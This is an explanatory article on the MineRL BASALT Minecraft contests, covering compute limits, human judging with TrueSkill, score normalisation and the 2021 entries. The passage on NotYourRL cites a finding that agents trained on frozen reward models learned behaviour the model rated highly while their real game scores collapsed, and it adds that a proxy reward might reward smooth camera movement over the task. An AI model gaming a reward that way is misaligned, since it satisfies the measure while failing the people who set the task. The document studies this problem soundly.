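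Live feedback was harder to organise than demonstrations or labels prepared in advance. During retraining it came from remote contractors, so a team had to build an interface that they could use after half an hour of training. The team's program might have to wait several hours for a contractor to become available, though the wait did not count towards the four days. AIcrowd also warned that contractors might struggle to play Minecraft well over the connection, which was a good reason not to ask them for live demonstrations.

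Comparisons between videos were more practical, but a team couldn't collect many in ten hours if the videos were long. The judges who ranked the 2022 agents took about five minutes over each comparison, which included answering several questions and writing down a reason. At that pace, a team could collect around 120 comparisons in ten hours, or 30 per task. With short clips and a single question, it could collect far more.

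Before retraining, the organisers deleted every file larger than 30 MB from a team's code, as they had also planned to do in 2021. This kept teams from getting around the limit on computing by uploading a network they had already trained for months. In 2022 the 30 MB limit also covered the total size of a team's own data and models. VPT and the official demonstrations were already on the retraining machine and did not count towards it. Entrants could upload other public networks within the limit, as long as these had not been trained on Minecraft and had been available by 1 July 2022.

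A team could hardly fit demonstrations of its own into 30 MB, since the BEDD recordings average about 47 MB each. Labels take up much less space. A team can mark which images in the official recordings show a cave and upload only the labels. The winning team of 2022 labelled images from those recordings to train its networks.

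## How human judges' choices became scores

The organisers ran each submitted agent in worlds they had picked in advance and saved videos of its attempts. Minecraft generates each world from a number called the world seed, so all the agents could start in the same places. Milani and colleagues' retrospective on the 2022 contest mentions ten seeds per task, but the BEDD paper lists eleven.

In each comparison, the judge saw two videos from the same world seed. This mattered most in the cave task, where success depends partly on how close the nearest cave is. Some luck remained because an agent that samples its actions can play the same world differently each time.

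In 2022, AIcrowd's website gave each judge one of the four tasks at random. It then chose the pair of agents whose comparison was expected to reduce uncertainty in the ratings the most. Comparing two evenly matched agents is more useful than comparing a human player with an agent that presses random keys, which adds almost no information because everyone knows the human will win.

The judge read the task description, watched both videos and answered specific questions, such as whether each player had made a waterfall. The judge then decided whether the left or right player did better overall, or whether it was a draw, and wrote at least 100 characters to justify the choice. Only the overall choice counted towards an agent's score.

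### The TrueSkill model

*TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel) describes the rating system that BASALT used. Microsoft built the system to match players of similar ability on Xbox Live, its online gaming service.

Each agent has a skill at the task, s, which nobody can observe directly. TrueSkill represents what the results so far suggest about this skill as a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean is the best estimate of the skill, and the deviation shows how uncertain that estimate is. An agent's performance in a single match, p, is its skill plus some random noise:

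p = s + noise, where s ~ N(μ, σ²) and noise ~ N(0, β²)

The agent with the higher performance wins. On Xbox Live, the noise represents the variation between a player's good and bad games. In BASALT, it also has to account for differences between judges, because each match result is one person's opinion.

After each match, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of both skills. The exact result isn't quite a bell curve, so TrueSkill replaces it with a bell curve that approximates it, and uses this as the starting point for the next match. For two agents the calculation is short, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its main steps. If agent i beats agent j and draws are impossible, then:

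c = √(2β² + σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

t = (μᵢ − μⱼ) / c

v = φ(t) / Φ(t) and w = v(v + t)

new μᵢ = μᵢ + (σᵢ² / c) · v

new μⱼ = μⱼ − (σⱼ² / c) · v

new σ² = σ² · (1 − (σ² / c²) · w), for each agent with its own σ

Here c is the standard deviation of the difference between the two performances. φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point, so Φ(t) is the probability that i would win, given the ratings before the match. If this probability was low, v is large and the ratings change a lot. An agent's rating also changes more when its σ is large, meaning its skill is less certain.

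Suppose a judge compares two new agents, A and B, and prefers A. On Xbox Live every player starts with a mean of 25 and a deviation of 25/3, or about 8.33, and β is half of that, about 4.17. With these values:

- c = √(2 × 17.36 + 69.44 + 69.44) ≈ 13.18
- t = 0, because the means are equal, so v ≈ 0.798 and w ≈ 0.637
- the means move by 69.44 / 13.18 × 0.798 ≈ 4.2
- each variance falls from 69.44 to 69.44 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.637) ≈ 51.8

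After one comparison, A is rated about 29.2 and B about 20.8, each with a deviation of about 7.19. The ratings differ by more than eight points, but both are still very uncertain.

If another judge compares the same two agents, A has a 76 per cent chance of winning, according to the ratings. A second win for A would move each mean by only 1.8 points. A win for B is less expected, so it would move each mean by 5.7 points, leaving A at 23.5 and B at 26.5.

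B would then lead by three points although each agent had won once. An exact calculation that used both results together would rate the two agents equally. TrueSkill processes matches one at a time and simplifies its estimate after each, so the order of the results affects the ratings. The effect becomes much smaller as the deviations shrink, but it is a drawback for a contest in which the agents never change and the order of the judgements should not matter.

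### What a draw does

To allow for draws, Herbrich and colleagues add a margin, ε. An agent now wins only if its performance is higher by more than ε, and any smaller difference is a draw. The margin depends on how often evenly matched agents are expected to draw:

probability of a draw = 2Φ(ε / (√2 · β)) − 1

On the Xbox scale, a 10 per cent draw rate corresponds to a margin of about 0.7 points, and an 80 per cent draw rate to about 7.6.

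A draw pulls the two means together. If A and B had drawn their second match, with a narrow draw margin, their means would have moved from 29.2 and 20.8 to about 26.1 and 23.9. A draw between two new agents leaves both means at 25 but reduces each deviation to about 6.5, more than a win does, because it shows that the two performances were almost the same. A win leaves the size of the difference unknown.

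Draws become less informative as the margin grows. With a margin of 7.6, a draw between new agents still leaves a deviation of about 6.7, but a win moves their means by 6.3 points instead of 4.2. TrueSkill gives the win more weight because a large margin implies that judges usually see no difference between agents.

When two agents are equally good or equally bad, a draw is the correct answer and gives TrueSkill a good deal of information. Milani and colleagues describe draws as uninformative, which is true in the sense that they don't help the organisers decide which of two teams should get the larger prize.

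### Why the organisers preferred TrueSkill

The older Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, gives each player a single number as a rating. The winner of a match takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. Elo doesn't estimate how uncertain a rating is, so chess organisers often treat a newcomer's rating as provisional for a fixed number of games, such as 20.

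In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues prefer TrueSkill mainly because it estimates how uncertain each agent's rating is. This lets a new agent's rating change quickly while an established agent's rating stays fairly steady, and it shows the organisers which agents need more comparisons. TrueSkill can also handle matches between more than two players, but BASALT didn't use this feature because its judges only compared pairs.

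The evidence that TrueSkill is more accurate than Elo for pairs is modest. Herbrich and colleagues tested both systems on results from the shooting game Halo 2. In one-against-one matches, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner 32.4 per cent of the time and Elo 33.2 per cent. The difference was larger when each system was tested on the fifth of matches that the other rated closest, with TrueSkill wrong 30.8 per cent of the time and Elo 40.6 per cent.

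BASALT had little need to update scores after every comparison, except to choose the next pair of agents. Once all the judgements were in, the organisers could have estimated every agent's skill from the whole set at once, using the formula that reward models use for comparisons between clips. The order of the judgements would then not have affected the scores, though with dozens of comparisons per agent the ranking would probably have been similar.

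Researchers now apply the same kind of rating to language models. *SelfGoal* (2024), a paper on agents built from language models, describes TrueSkill for games between several players. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends using TrueSkill's uncertainty estimate to find models that need more evaluation data. A model that has won its first few comparisons may have a high mean through luck, and its large standard deviation shows that the mean is still uncertain. BASALT's final scores used only the means, whereas Xbox Live shows players μ − 3σ so that nobody reaches the top of the list after a few lucky games.

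The organisers asked judges to compare agents rather than give each one a mark out of ten. Milani and colleagues objected to such marks because the tasks are so hard that many agents complete only part of them. Suppose an agent climbs a hill, finds a good ledge and never pours the water. One judge may give it 2 for failing and another 6 for getting close, and neither is clearly wrong. If both judges see it next to an agent that walks in circles at the bottom of the hill, they will probably agree on which is better, because they don't need a shared scale to compare the two.

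TrueSkill assumes that all the agents can be ranked in a single order. Judges may prefer agent A's waterfall to B's because it is taller, B's to C's because the picture is better, and C's to A's because C chose a prettier valley. Because TrueSkill gives each agent one number, it can only treat a cycle like this as noise.

### From four ratings to one score

Each agent had a TrueSkill rating for each of the four tasks. Averaging the means of these ratings directly would give too much weight to tasks with widely spread ratings. In their 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues therefore planned to rescale each task's ratings to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

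This creates a problem when all the agents are about equally bad at a task. Their ratings then differ only by chance, and rescaling stretches these tiny differences until they count as much as real ones. For the actual contest, the organisers added a floor to the divisor:

normalised score = (x − mean) / max(sd, 1)

Here x is the agent's TrueSkill mean for the task, and "mean" and "sd" are the average and standard deviation of all agents' TrueSkill means on that task. This sd is not the σ that TrueSkill estimates for a single agent.

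Suppose that five agents have these ratings on two tasks:

| Agent | House rating | House score without floor | House score with floor | Cave rating | Cave score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 25.2 | 1.26 | 0.20 | 20 | −1.21 |
| Q | 25.1 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 22 | −0.73 |
| R | 25.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 25 | 0.00 |
| S | 24.9 | −0.63 | −0.10 | 28 | 0.73 |
| T | 24.8 | −1.26 | −0.20 | 30 | 1.21 |

The standard deviation is only 0.16 for the house ratings but 4.1 for the cave ratings. Without the floor of 1, P comes out slightly ahead of T, averaging 0.03 against −0.03, because P's narrow and probably meaningless lead in the house task cancels out T's ten-point lead in the cave task. With the floor, T averages 0.51 and P −0.51. The cave scores are the same either way, because their standard deviation is already above 1.

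The floor affected the house scores in 2021. The published house scores of all ten ranked teams and the baseline lie between −0.12 and 0.18, so their TrueSkill means differed by at most about 0.3 points. The retrospective by Shah and colleagues gives a typical deviation of 0.7 for a single agent's rating, so the judges found no reliable difference between any of them.

A floor of 1 also suits that level of uncertainty. If two independent ratings each have a standard deviation of 0.7, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1. An agent that leads by one point then has about an 84 per cent chance of being truly better.

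The last step was to combine the four normalised scores. The 2022 retrospective describes adding them, but its leaderboard shows their average. Both methods give the same ranking.

### The judges of 2021 and 2022

In 2021 a small group of hired contractors judged the agents. Shah and colleagues thank eight of them by name. The organisers collected comparisons until the ranking was reasonably stable, which took thousands. This is about as many as one would expect with TrueSkill. On the Xbox scale, an agent needs about a hundred comparisons with evenly matched opponents to reduce its deviation from 8.33 to 0.7. For eleven agents and four tasks, with two agents in every comparison, that makes roughly 2,200 comparisons.

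The proposal set aside two weeks for this work. The organisers finished only about a week before the conference workshop, and recommended allowing three months in future contests.

In 2022 the organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Workers could apply only if they had completed more than 10,000 jobs and clients had accepted at least 99 per cent of their work. They also had to pass a multiple-choice quiz about Minecraft, with questions such as which creatures can hurt the player, by getting at least 65 per cent of the tick boxes right. Random ticking would get about half of them right, so the quiz could exclude people who had never played but did not guarantee expertise.

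The organisers estimated that a comparison would take 15 minutes and paid $3.75 for each answer, which would have been $15 an hour. The judges needed only about five minutes, so they earned closer to $44 an hour.

The judges' speed is a little worrying for the house task. An attempt could last 12 minutes, but judges averaged just over six minutes per comparison, including the questions and the written justification. They probably skipped through many of the longer videos or watched them sped up. They could still see whether there was a house at the end, but may easily have missed the agent knocking a hole in someone else's house.

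The organisers read the written justifications to find careless answers, such as those with duplicated or irrelevant text. They removed 417 answers, about 12 per cent of the total, and kept 3,049 from 65 workers. Milani and colleagues recommend this method to other contests because the justifications helped a great deal with filtering. They could not show that the remaining answers were correct, since these tasks have no answer key.

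No single worker gave more than about 10 per cent of the answers, which Milani and colleagues regard as a healthy diversity. But around ten workers gave over 100 answers each, and together at least a third of the total. The 2022 judging depended less on a few people's tastes than the 2021 judging did, but the figure of 65 overstates the difference.

The judging cost $14,849, including bonuses for workers who helped to fix problems with the form. The 3,049 answers covered 17 agents: 13 from teams, the baseline, an agent that acted at random and two human experts. The cost per agent was about $870, almost nine times the $100 that the organisers had expected in 2021. Each agent took part in about 90 comparisons per task.

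### Why judges chose a draw less often

The judges answered "draw" much less often in the second year. According to Milani and colleagues, 80 per cent of the answers in 2021 were draws. They cite the 2021 retrospective for this figure, but that paper does not give a draw rate. For 2022 they published the counts for each task:

| Task | Answers | Draws | Draw rate | Answers with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
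| FindCave | 722 | 201 | 28% | 521 |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 210 | 31% | 472 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 404 | 44% | 510 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 320 | 44% | 411 |

The animal and house tasks had more draws, probably because most agents failed at them in similar ways. The organisers collected extra answers for these two tasks to compensate. This worked for the animal task, but the house task still had the fewest answers in which the judge picked a winner.

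One explanation for the fall in draws since 2021 is that the agents improved. All the 2022 entries could find their way around the world, so judges had more behaviour to compare. Milani and colleagues point out that the change of judges may be responsible instead. A contractor who sees two agents fail may call it a draw, while a Mechanical Turk worker may look for a reason to prefer one. The 2022 form may have encouraged judges to look for differences by asking several detailed questions before the overall choice.

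The mix of agents had also changed, but this is unlikely to explain the whole fall in the draw rate. In 2022 the judges saw two human players and an agent that pressed random keys, and they could easily tell these apart from the others. If every pair of the 17 agents had been equally likely, about a third of comparisons would have included at least one of these three. Even if none of those comparisons had ended in a draw, the draw rate for the rest would have been about 56 per cent, still well below 80. The removal of careless answers can't explain the fall either, because if all 417 had been draws, the overall rate would have been 45 per cent instead of 37.

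The draw rates are even harder to interpret because they depend on how the organisers chose pairs, as well as on the agents and judges. The organisers looked for the most informative comparisons, which tend to be between agents with similar ratings, and such agents draw more often.

The organisers could have tested whether the agents or the judging caused the fall in draws by showing some of the 2021 videos to the 2022 judges. If these judges had also called 80 per cent of them draws, the change in agents would be the likely explanation. Without such a test, the lower rate is weak evidence that either the agents or the judging had improved, since a judge who picked winners at random would never answer "draw".

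### The limits of a relative score

A normalised score depends on which other agents took part. In the invented example above, T scored 1.21 on the cave task. Suppose the organisers add two human players with ratings of 40, and the five agents keep their old ratings. The average rises from 25 to 29.3 and the standard deviation from 4.1 to 8.1, so T's score drops to 0.09 even though its ability to find caves hasn't changed.

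The winning teams' overall scores, 0.67 in 2021 and 0.73 in 2022, are probably on different scales. The 2021 leaderboard contains only the teams and the baseline, while the spread of the published 2022 scores suggests that the organisers included the human players when they calculated the average and standard deviation. Shah and colleagues had already warned against comparing scores from different years.

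The score also doesn't show whether an agent did the task. In a written justification from 2022, one judge said that the player on the left couldn't climb the mountain, while the player on the right hadn't finished the waterfall task but at least seemed able to find its way around. The judge's choice of the player on the right counted as a full win, though that agent had failed the task. TrueSkill ranks the agents in a contest even if all of them fail.

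The 2022 scores included human players and a random agent, so readers could see where the teams stood between the two. TrueSkill ratings also relate directly to the organisers' definition of human level, because judges should prefer an agent to a human player about half the time if the two have equal ratings. Scores below human level are still hard to interpret, since an agent rated halfway between the random agent and the human players has not necessarily completed half the task, or completed the task half the time.

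The BEDD paper offers a partial remedy, in which judges compare a new agent with the videos from 2022 and researchers combine the new answers with the 3,049 old ones. The old agents serve as fixed points, so researchers could place several later methods on the same scale without paying for all the judging again. But the new answers would still come from different judges, and the fall in draws shows how much answers can change from one contest to the next.

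## The 2021 entries and what they achieved

About 300 people registered for the 2021 contest, but only ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. Most participants modified the organisers' baseline, and Shah and colleagues count about five teams that developed their own method. KAIROS, obsidian and NotYourRL took the top three places, with overall scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. The next team scored 0.05 and the baseline −0.21.

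KAIROS wrote much of its agent by hand. Obsidian and NotYourRL submitted agents that imitated the human players, although NotYourRL had set out to do more.

### KAIROS: scripts with learned parts

The four members of KAIROS worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, Columbia University and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks in Minecraft* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) describes their agent. The team first tried to train networks on whole tasks, but 40 to 80 demonstrations per task were too few for behavioural cloning to produce good agents. GAIL, the imitation method from the Hopper experiment, needed more computing time than they had.

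They then broke each task into steps and wrote a state machine, which is a program that carries out one step at a time and moves on when a given condition holds. For the waterfall, the steps were:

1. Explore the mountains, using a movement policy learned from the demonstrations.
2. When an image classifier detects that the agent is at the top of a mountain, place a few extra blocks to make the waterfall higher.
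3. Look down and empty the bucket.
4. Walk forward, away from the waterfall.
5. Turn around and throw the snowball to end the attempt.

The agent relies on learning only to explore and to detect the mountain top. It doesn't have to learn when to empty the bucket, the one click that the baseline rarely got right.

The team trained a separate movement policy for each task by imitation, after removing all other actions from the demonstrations. The classifier, a second network, used the agent's 64-by-64-pixel view to detect twelve kinds of scene, such as the inside of a cave, a large body of water ahead, or an open space of about six by six blocks. To train it, people labelled 81,888 images from the demonstrations. More than half showed none of the twelve scenes, and only about 1,050 (1.3 per cent) showed the inside of a cave.

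A classifier that never detected a cave would be right almost 99 per cent of the time on such data. The team therefore drew rare scenes more often during training, giving each class i a weight of

1 − Nᵢ / M

where Nᵢ is the number of labels for that class and M is the total. If these weights are scaled to add up to 1, cave interiors make up about 8 per cent of the training examples, and images with no relevant scene fall from 54 per cent to about 4. Behavioural cloning has a similar problem with rare clicks, but here the labels made the rare cases easy to pick out.

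For the animal task, the agent also had to remember where it had seen animals and where it had built the pen. The rules barred it from reading its position from the game, so it estimated its position from its own actions. Minecraft players walk at about 4.3 metres per second, or 0.216 metres per game step. The agent added up its horizontal camera turns to get its direction and moved its estimated position 0.216 metres for each game step it spent walking, or further when sprinting. When the classifier detected a scene, the agent marked it on a map.

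The position estimate works as long as the agent really moves. The team had no reliable way to detect when the agent was stuck, so the estimate kept changing while it walked against an obstacle. Five seconds of walking in place would put the map off by more than 21 metres. Watkins (2022) notes in *Learning Mobile Manipulation* that the movement policy did not use the estimated position, so these errors affected only the scripts that depended on the map.

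In the animal task, the agent looked for an open space and built a pen there by replaying a person's actions from one of the demonstrations. It went to the nearest animals on its map, lured them to the pen with food, then walked away and turned around to end the attempt. It also built its house by replaying recorded actions. A replay can't choose materials that match the village or adjust the walls to a slope, which probably limited the house's quality. Another script got the agent out of the water whenever the classifier detected that it was swimming.

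### How much the learned parts helped

Goecks and colleagues compared their agent with the human demonstrations and two simpler agents. One used behavioural cloning alone. The other kept the scripts, the map and the classifier, but explored with random movements instead of the learned policy. Goecks and colleagues call this second agent "engineered", but its classifier was still a trained network, so comparing it with the full agent tests the movement policy and doesn't show how an agent with no learned parts would do.

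The team collected ten videos of each agent and of human players for each task, 160 in all. Seven judges made 268 comparisons, in which they chose the player that did the task best, the fastest one and the most human-like one. The judges could also answer "none". These are the TrueSkill means for doing the task best:

| Task | Behavioural cloning | Scripts with random exploring | Scripts with learned exploring | Human players |
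|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| MakeWaterfall | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| Average | 20.3 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 32.6 |

The full agent's average TrueSkill rating was 5.2 points higher than that of behavioural cloning and 1.3 points higher than that of the agent that explored at random. Goecks and colleagues report these leads as 25.6 and 5.3 per cent, but the percentages mean little because a TrueSkill rating has no natural zero. It is better to compare the leads with the uncertainty of the ratings, which have standard deviations between 1.2 and 2.5 points for a single task. If the errors in the four tasks are independent, the lead over behavioural cloning is more than four times its standard deviation, so the scripts and classifier almost certainly helped.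 The lead over the agent that explored at random is only about 1.3 times its standard deviation.

The learned movement policy seems to have helped a little, but the evidence is weak. In the cave task, the three agents were so close that the judges may have seen no real difference. The agent that imitated people looking for caves did hardly better than one that wandered at random, although one would expect it to have learned where to look. In the house task, random exploring got the higher rating, but this difference is also well within the error.

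The judges rated the full agent above the human players at making waterfalls, and preferred it in 70 per cent of the direct comparisons. That figure rests on few judgements, because the 268 comparisons were spread over four tasks and six possible pairs, an average of about eleven for each pair on each task. Goecks and colleagues also note that the human players were not always able or willing to do the task as described. The result is better evidence about the quality of the 2021 demonstrations than about whether the agent had reached human level.

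KAIROS also won the $500 prize for the most human-like agent in the contest. Although its agent was largely scripted, in the team's own test it looked more human than behavioural cloning on every task. Goecks and colleagues attribute this to a script for getting out of the water after falling in, which the cloned agent lacked.

### Obsidian: imitation with a single Q-function

Obsidian had two members, Edmund Mills and Divyansh Garg. They used an imitation method that Garg had developed with Chakraborty and other colleagues (*IQ-Learn*, 2021). They labelled no images and wrote no building scripts.

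The method learns a Q-function, Q(s, a), which gives the total future reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts well afterwards. (The version here also gives some credit for keeping the choice of actions varied.) In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes first and training works out Q from it. IQ-Learn starts from demonstrations and looks for a Q-function that would explain them. Any such function implies a policy, a value for each situation, and a reward:

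π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)]

The sums run over all possible actions a′. The situation after the action is s′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent on a ledge can either empty the bucket (Q = 2) or walk on (Q = 0). It empties the bucket with 88 per cent probability, and the ledge has a value of about 2.13. If the next situation has an average value of 1.5 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward for emptying the bucket is 2 − 0.99 × 1.5, or about 0.5.

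Training adjusts Q to maximise

J(Q) = E_demo[φ(Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ) · E[V(s₀)]

E_demo is an average over the demonstrations and s₀ is a starting situation. The expression inside φ is the implied reward, so the first term is larger when the implied rewards for the players' actions are good. The second term stops the network from raising Q for every action, because that would also raise the value of the starting situations. One φ that Garg and colleagues recommend is φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), where α is a positive constant. This function penalises implied rewards far from zero.

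The link with behavioural cloning becomes clear if the second term is also estimated from the demonstrations. The objective then simplifies to

E_demo[log π(a | s)] − (1/4α) · E_demo[r(s, a)²]

Behavioural cloning maximises only the first part. The penalty adds information about consequences, because r depends on the situation that each action leads to. Behavioural cloning treats each image-action pair in the recordings separately, whereas IQ-Learn's values must be consistent from one step to the next.

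Obsidian used the online version of the method, in which the agent also plays the game during training. Garg and colleagues got the best results when half of the training examples came from the agent's own attempts. Training on these attempts helps with a common weakness of behavioural cloning, where a small mistake takes the agent somewhere the demonstrators never went and it has no data on what to do.

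Earlier methods such as GAIL use one network to supply the reward and another to act. The two are trained against each other, which makes training unstable. IQ-Learn needs only one network for both when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. In the paper's tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it matched an expert after a single demonstration, scoring about 3,550 points, compared with the roughly 1,000 the robot can get by standing still.

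Those tests used a hidden programmed reward, a setup that BASALT's organisers distrusted. In BASALT, the method had at least 40 demonstrations per task and still produced agents well below human level. Minecraft is also much harder to perceive and navigate than Hopper's world, so the missing reward may explain only part of the difference.

### Why memory helped with the waterfall

Obsidian's network contained an LSTM (long short-term memory), a component that carries information from earlier steps to later ones. Shah and colleagues report that this let the agent learn to swim, which requires repeating the same action many times in a row. In the waterfall task, the agent learned to stay near its waterfall and end the attempt, whereas without the LSTM it tended to move away. This difference often decided whether the attempt succeeded.

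An agent without memory can hardly tell its own waterfall from a natural one, as AIcrowd had warned. Obsidian's agent had another clue, because its list of carried items would show an empty bucket after it poured the water. But the list doesn't show how long ago the agent poured the water or which way it has walked since. An agent with its back to the waterfall needs that information to know to turn around. The waterfall agent gained more than the others from training on longer sequences, which fits this explanation.

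The team used almost the same method for all four tasks and changed only a few settings, such as the size of the network and the length of training. It made some choices by hand, including removing periods of inactivity from the demonstrations and letting the agent end an attempt only when the network gave that action a high enough probability. Without this threshold, the agent tended to stop too early.

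### NotYourRL: the reward model that the team left out

NotYourRL, a team of five, largely followed the method in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). In that method, an agent first learns from demonstrations and then improves through reinforcement learning, with a reward model in place of the game's score. While the agent practises, people keep comparing new clips of its behaviour, and researchers use these comparisons to update the reward model.

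The method trains the agent itself with deep Q-learning from demonstrations, in which a network learns a Q-function from both the demonstrations and the agent's own experience. One part of the loss makes the values consistent with the rewards, and another pushes the value of the demonstrator's action above the values of all other actions by a fixed margin. The second part needs no reward, so the agent can begin by imitation alone.

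The reward model gives each image o a predicted reward r̂(o), and the score of a clip is the sum over its images. With these sums as scores and β at 1, the formula for choices between clips becomes

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(Σ₁ r̂(o)) / (exp(Σ₁ r̂(o)) + exp(Σ₂ r̂(o)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

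L = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1)]

over all the compared pairs. If the person chose clip 1, then μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0, and if the person found the clips equally good, both are ½. When clip 1 leads by two points, the loss is 0.13 if the person chooses it and 2.13 if the person chooses clip 2, so a surprising choice changes the model much more. People judge only whole clips, but the sum lets training work out a reward for each image, which the agent needs in order to learn from individual steps.

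In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, this combination did better than imitation alone in most of the nine Atari games they tried. They also tested what happens when the comparisons stop, by freezing finished reward models and training new agents on them. In three games, the agents learned behaviour that the reward model scored highly, but their actual game scores collapsed.

NotYourRL ran short of time and replaced the human choices with automatic ones. Its program ranked any clip of a human player above any clip of the agent, and any clip of the agent above one of random play. It also ranked clips from late in an attempt above earlier ones, assuming that most of the reward comes near the end. Ibarz and colleagues had also ranked human clips above agent clips, but only in addition to thousands of other comparisons, and doing so made results worse in Breakout, where the demonstrations were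 poor.

The reward model learned to predict these automatic choices with more than 80 per cent accuracy in all four tasks. But training the agents on the predicted rewards did not visibly improve their behaviour, so the team dropped the reward model and submitted only the networks it had trained by imitation. The organisers still gave the team the $500 prize for the most creative research.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. Unlike a human player, a random agent jerks the camera about, so a model could get many pairs right from camera movement alone. An agent trained on such a model might learn to move smoothly without ever building a pen. The accuracy measured how well the model had learned the team's labelling rules, but nobody had checked whether those rules matched what a judge would want.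 In Atari, researchers could have compared the predicted reward with the game's score, but the BASALT tasks had no score, so the team had to watch the agents.

The team never trained a reward model on real human choices, so the failure doesn't show that reward models are useless for BASALT's tasks. It also doesn't rule out inferring preferences from demonstrations. *DIP-RL* (2023) later used inferred preferences to train an agent to chop trees in Minecraft, with results competitive with other methods, though a program can easily score tree chopping, unlike BASALT's tasks.

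### How firm the ranking was

Shah and colleagues published these normalised scores:

| Team | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | CreateVillageAnimalPen | BuildVillageHouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| mina | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| yamato.kataoka | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
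| Reforcos_de_Minecraft | −0.17 | −0.60 | 0.18 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| UEF | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.49 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Baseline | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| chrischongtt | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| Granite | −0.41 | 0.10 | −0.61 | −1.12 | 0.00 |
| PA-P | −0.49 | −0.36 | −0.76 | −0.79 | −0.05 |

KAIROS won because of its score in the waterfall task, where its lead of 2.6 points was by far the largest in the table. Its cave and house scores were almost the same as the baseline's. Obsidian was more consistent, with the best cave score and the second-best score in each of the other tasks.

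The published scores make it possible to check how much the result depends on the choice of tasks and on the scoring:

| Scores used | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tasks | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Without FindCave | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.58 | −0.20 |
| Without MakeWaterfall | −0.05 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Without CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
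| Without BuildVillageHouse | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| All four tasks, no floor on the divisor | 0.49 | 1.28 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Without the waterfall task, KAIROS falls to fourth place, less than 0.1 above the baseline. It stays first if any other task is left out.

The last row shows the result under the organisers' original plan, which rescaled every task to the same spread. Obsidian would have won easily and KAIROS would have come fourth, partly because rescaling magnifies the meaningless differences between the houses, the problem the floor was meant to solve. But obsidian still comes first if we leave out the house task and rescale the other three, with 1.16 to NotYourRL's 1.02 and KAIROS's 0.87. The floor gave more weight to the waterfall task, where the agents differed most, and that decided the order of the winners.

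Chance could also have changed the order. A TrueSkill rating had a typical standard deviation of 0.7, so the average of four independent ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.35, and the difference between two such averages about 0.5. KAIROS led obsidian by only 0.06 and NotYourRL by 0.12, so the chance that it was truly better on the organisers' measure is about 55 per cent against obsidian and 60 per cent against NotYourRL. Shah and colleagues agree that another round of judging might have put the three in a different order. The order affected the prize money, since first prize was $5,000 and second prize $3,000, according to AIcrowd.

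The gap of 0.50 between NotYourRL and mina is more convincing but still only about one standard deviation. Shah and colleagues call the difference between the top three and everyone else large. It is large compared with the gaps within the top three, but one team from each group could plausibly have swapped places.

The public leaderboard was much less reliable. Visitors to the website and other entrants compared the videos during the contest, but they made too few comparisons for a stable ranking. In AIcrowd's list of house submissions, an entry by Mills of obsidian has a TrueSkill mean of 32.5, nearly five points above the next entry shown, each with a standard deviation of about 2.7. After the contractors made their comparisons, the best and worst house agents were only 0.3 points apart. Shah and colleagues say that the final order of the teams was completely different from the public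 one, so entrants who had used the leaderboard to choose between versions of their agent had relied largely on noise.

### The distance from human players

The organisers published no human scores for 2021, so the leaderboard shows only how the agents compared with one another. Shah and colleagues concluded that nobody had made much progress on the house-building task. KAIROS's test supports this: human players scored 15 TrueSkill points higher than its full agent on that task. With TrueSkill's standard settings, that gap means a judge would prefer the human house more than 99 per cent of the time.

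The cave task was meant to be easy, and the best agents clearly beat the baseline at it. They still found caves far less often than people do, according to Shah and colleagues. KAIROS's agent, which was no better than the baseline at this task, trailed the human players by almost eight points in the team's test, which means judges would choose the human about nine times out of ten.

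## The 2022 entries, built on a pretrained Minecraft model

In 2021 the teams spent much of their effort getting agents to move sensibly, and they needed special measures even to make them swim. In 2022 entrants could start from VPT (Video PreTraining), a network that OpenAI had trained to imitate people playing Minecraft in online videos. VPT could already swim, cross rough ground and chop down trees. But it had no way to take instructions about which task to do, so the teams had to find ways to direct it.

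### Learning from videos without recorded actions

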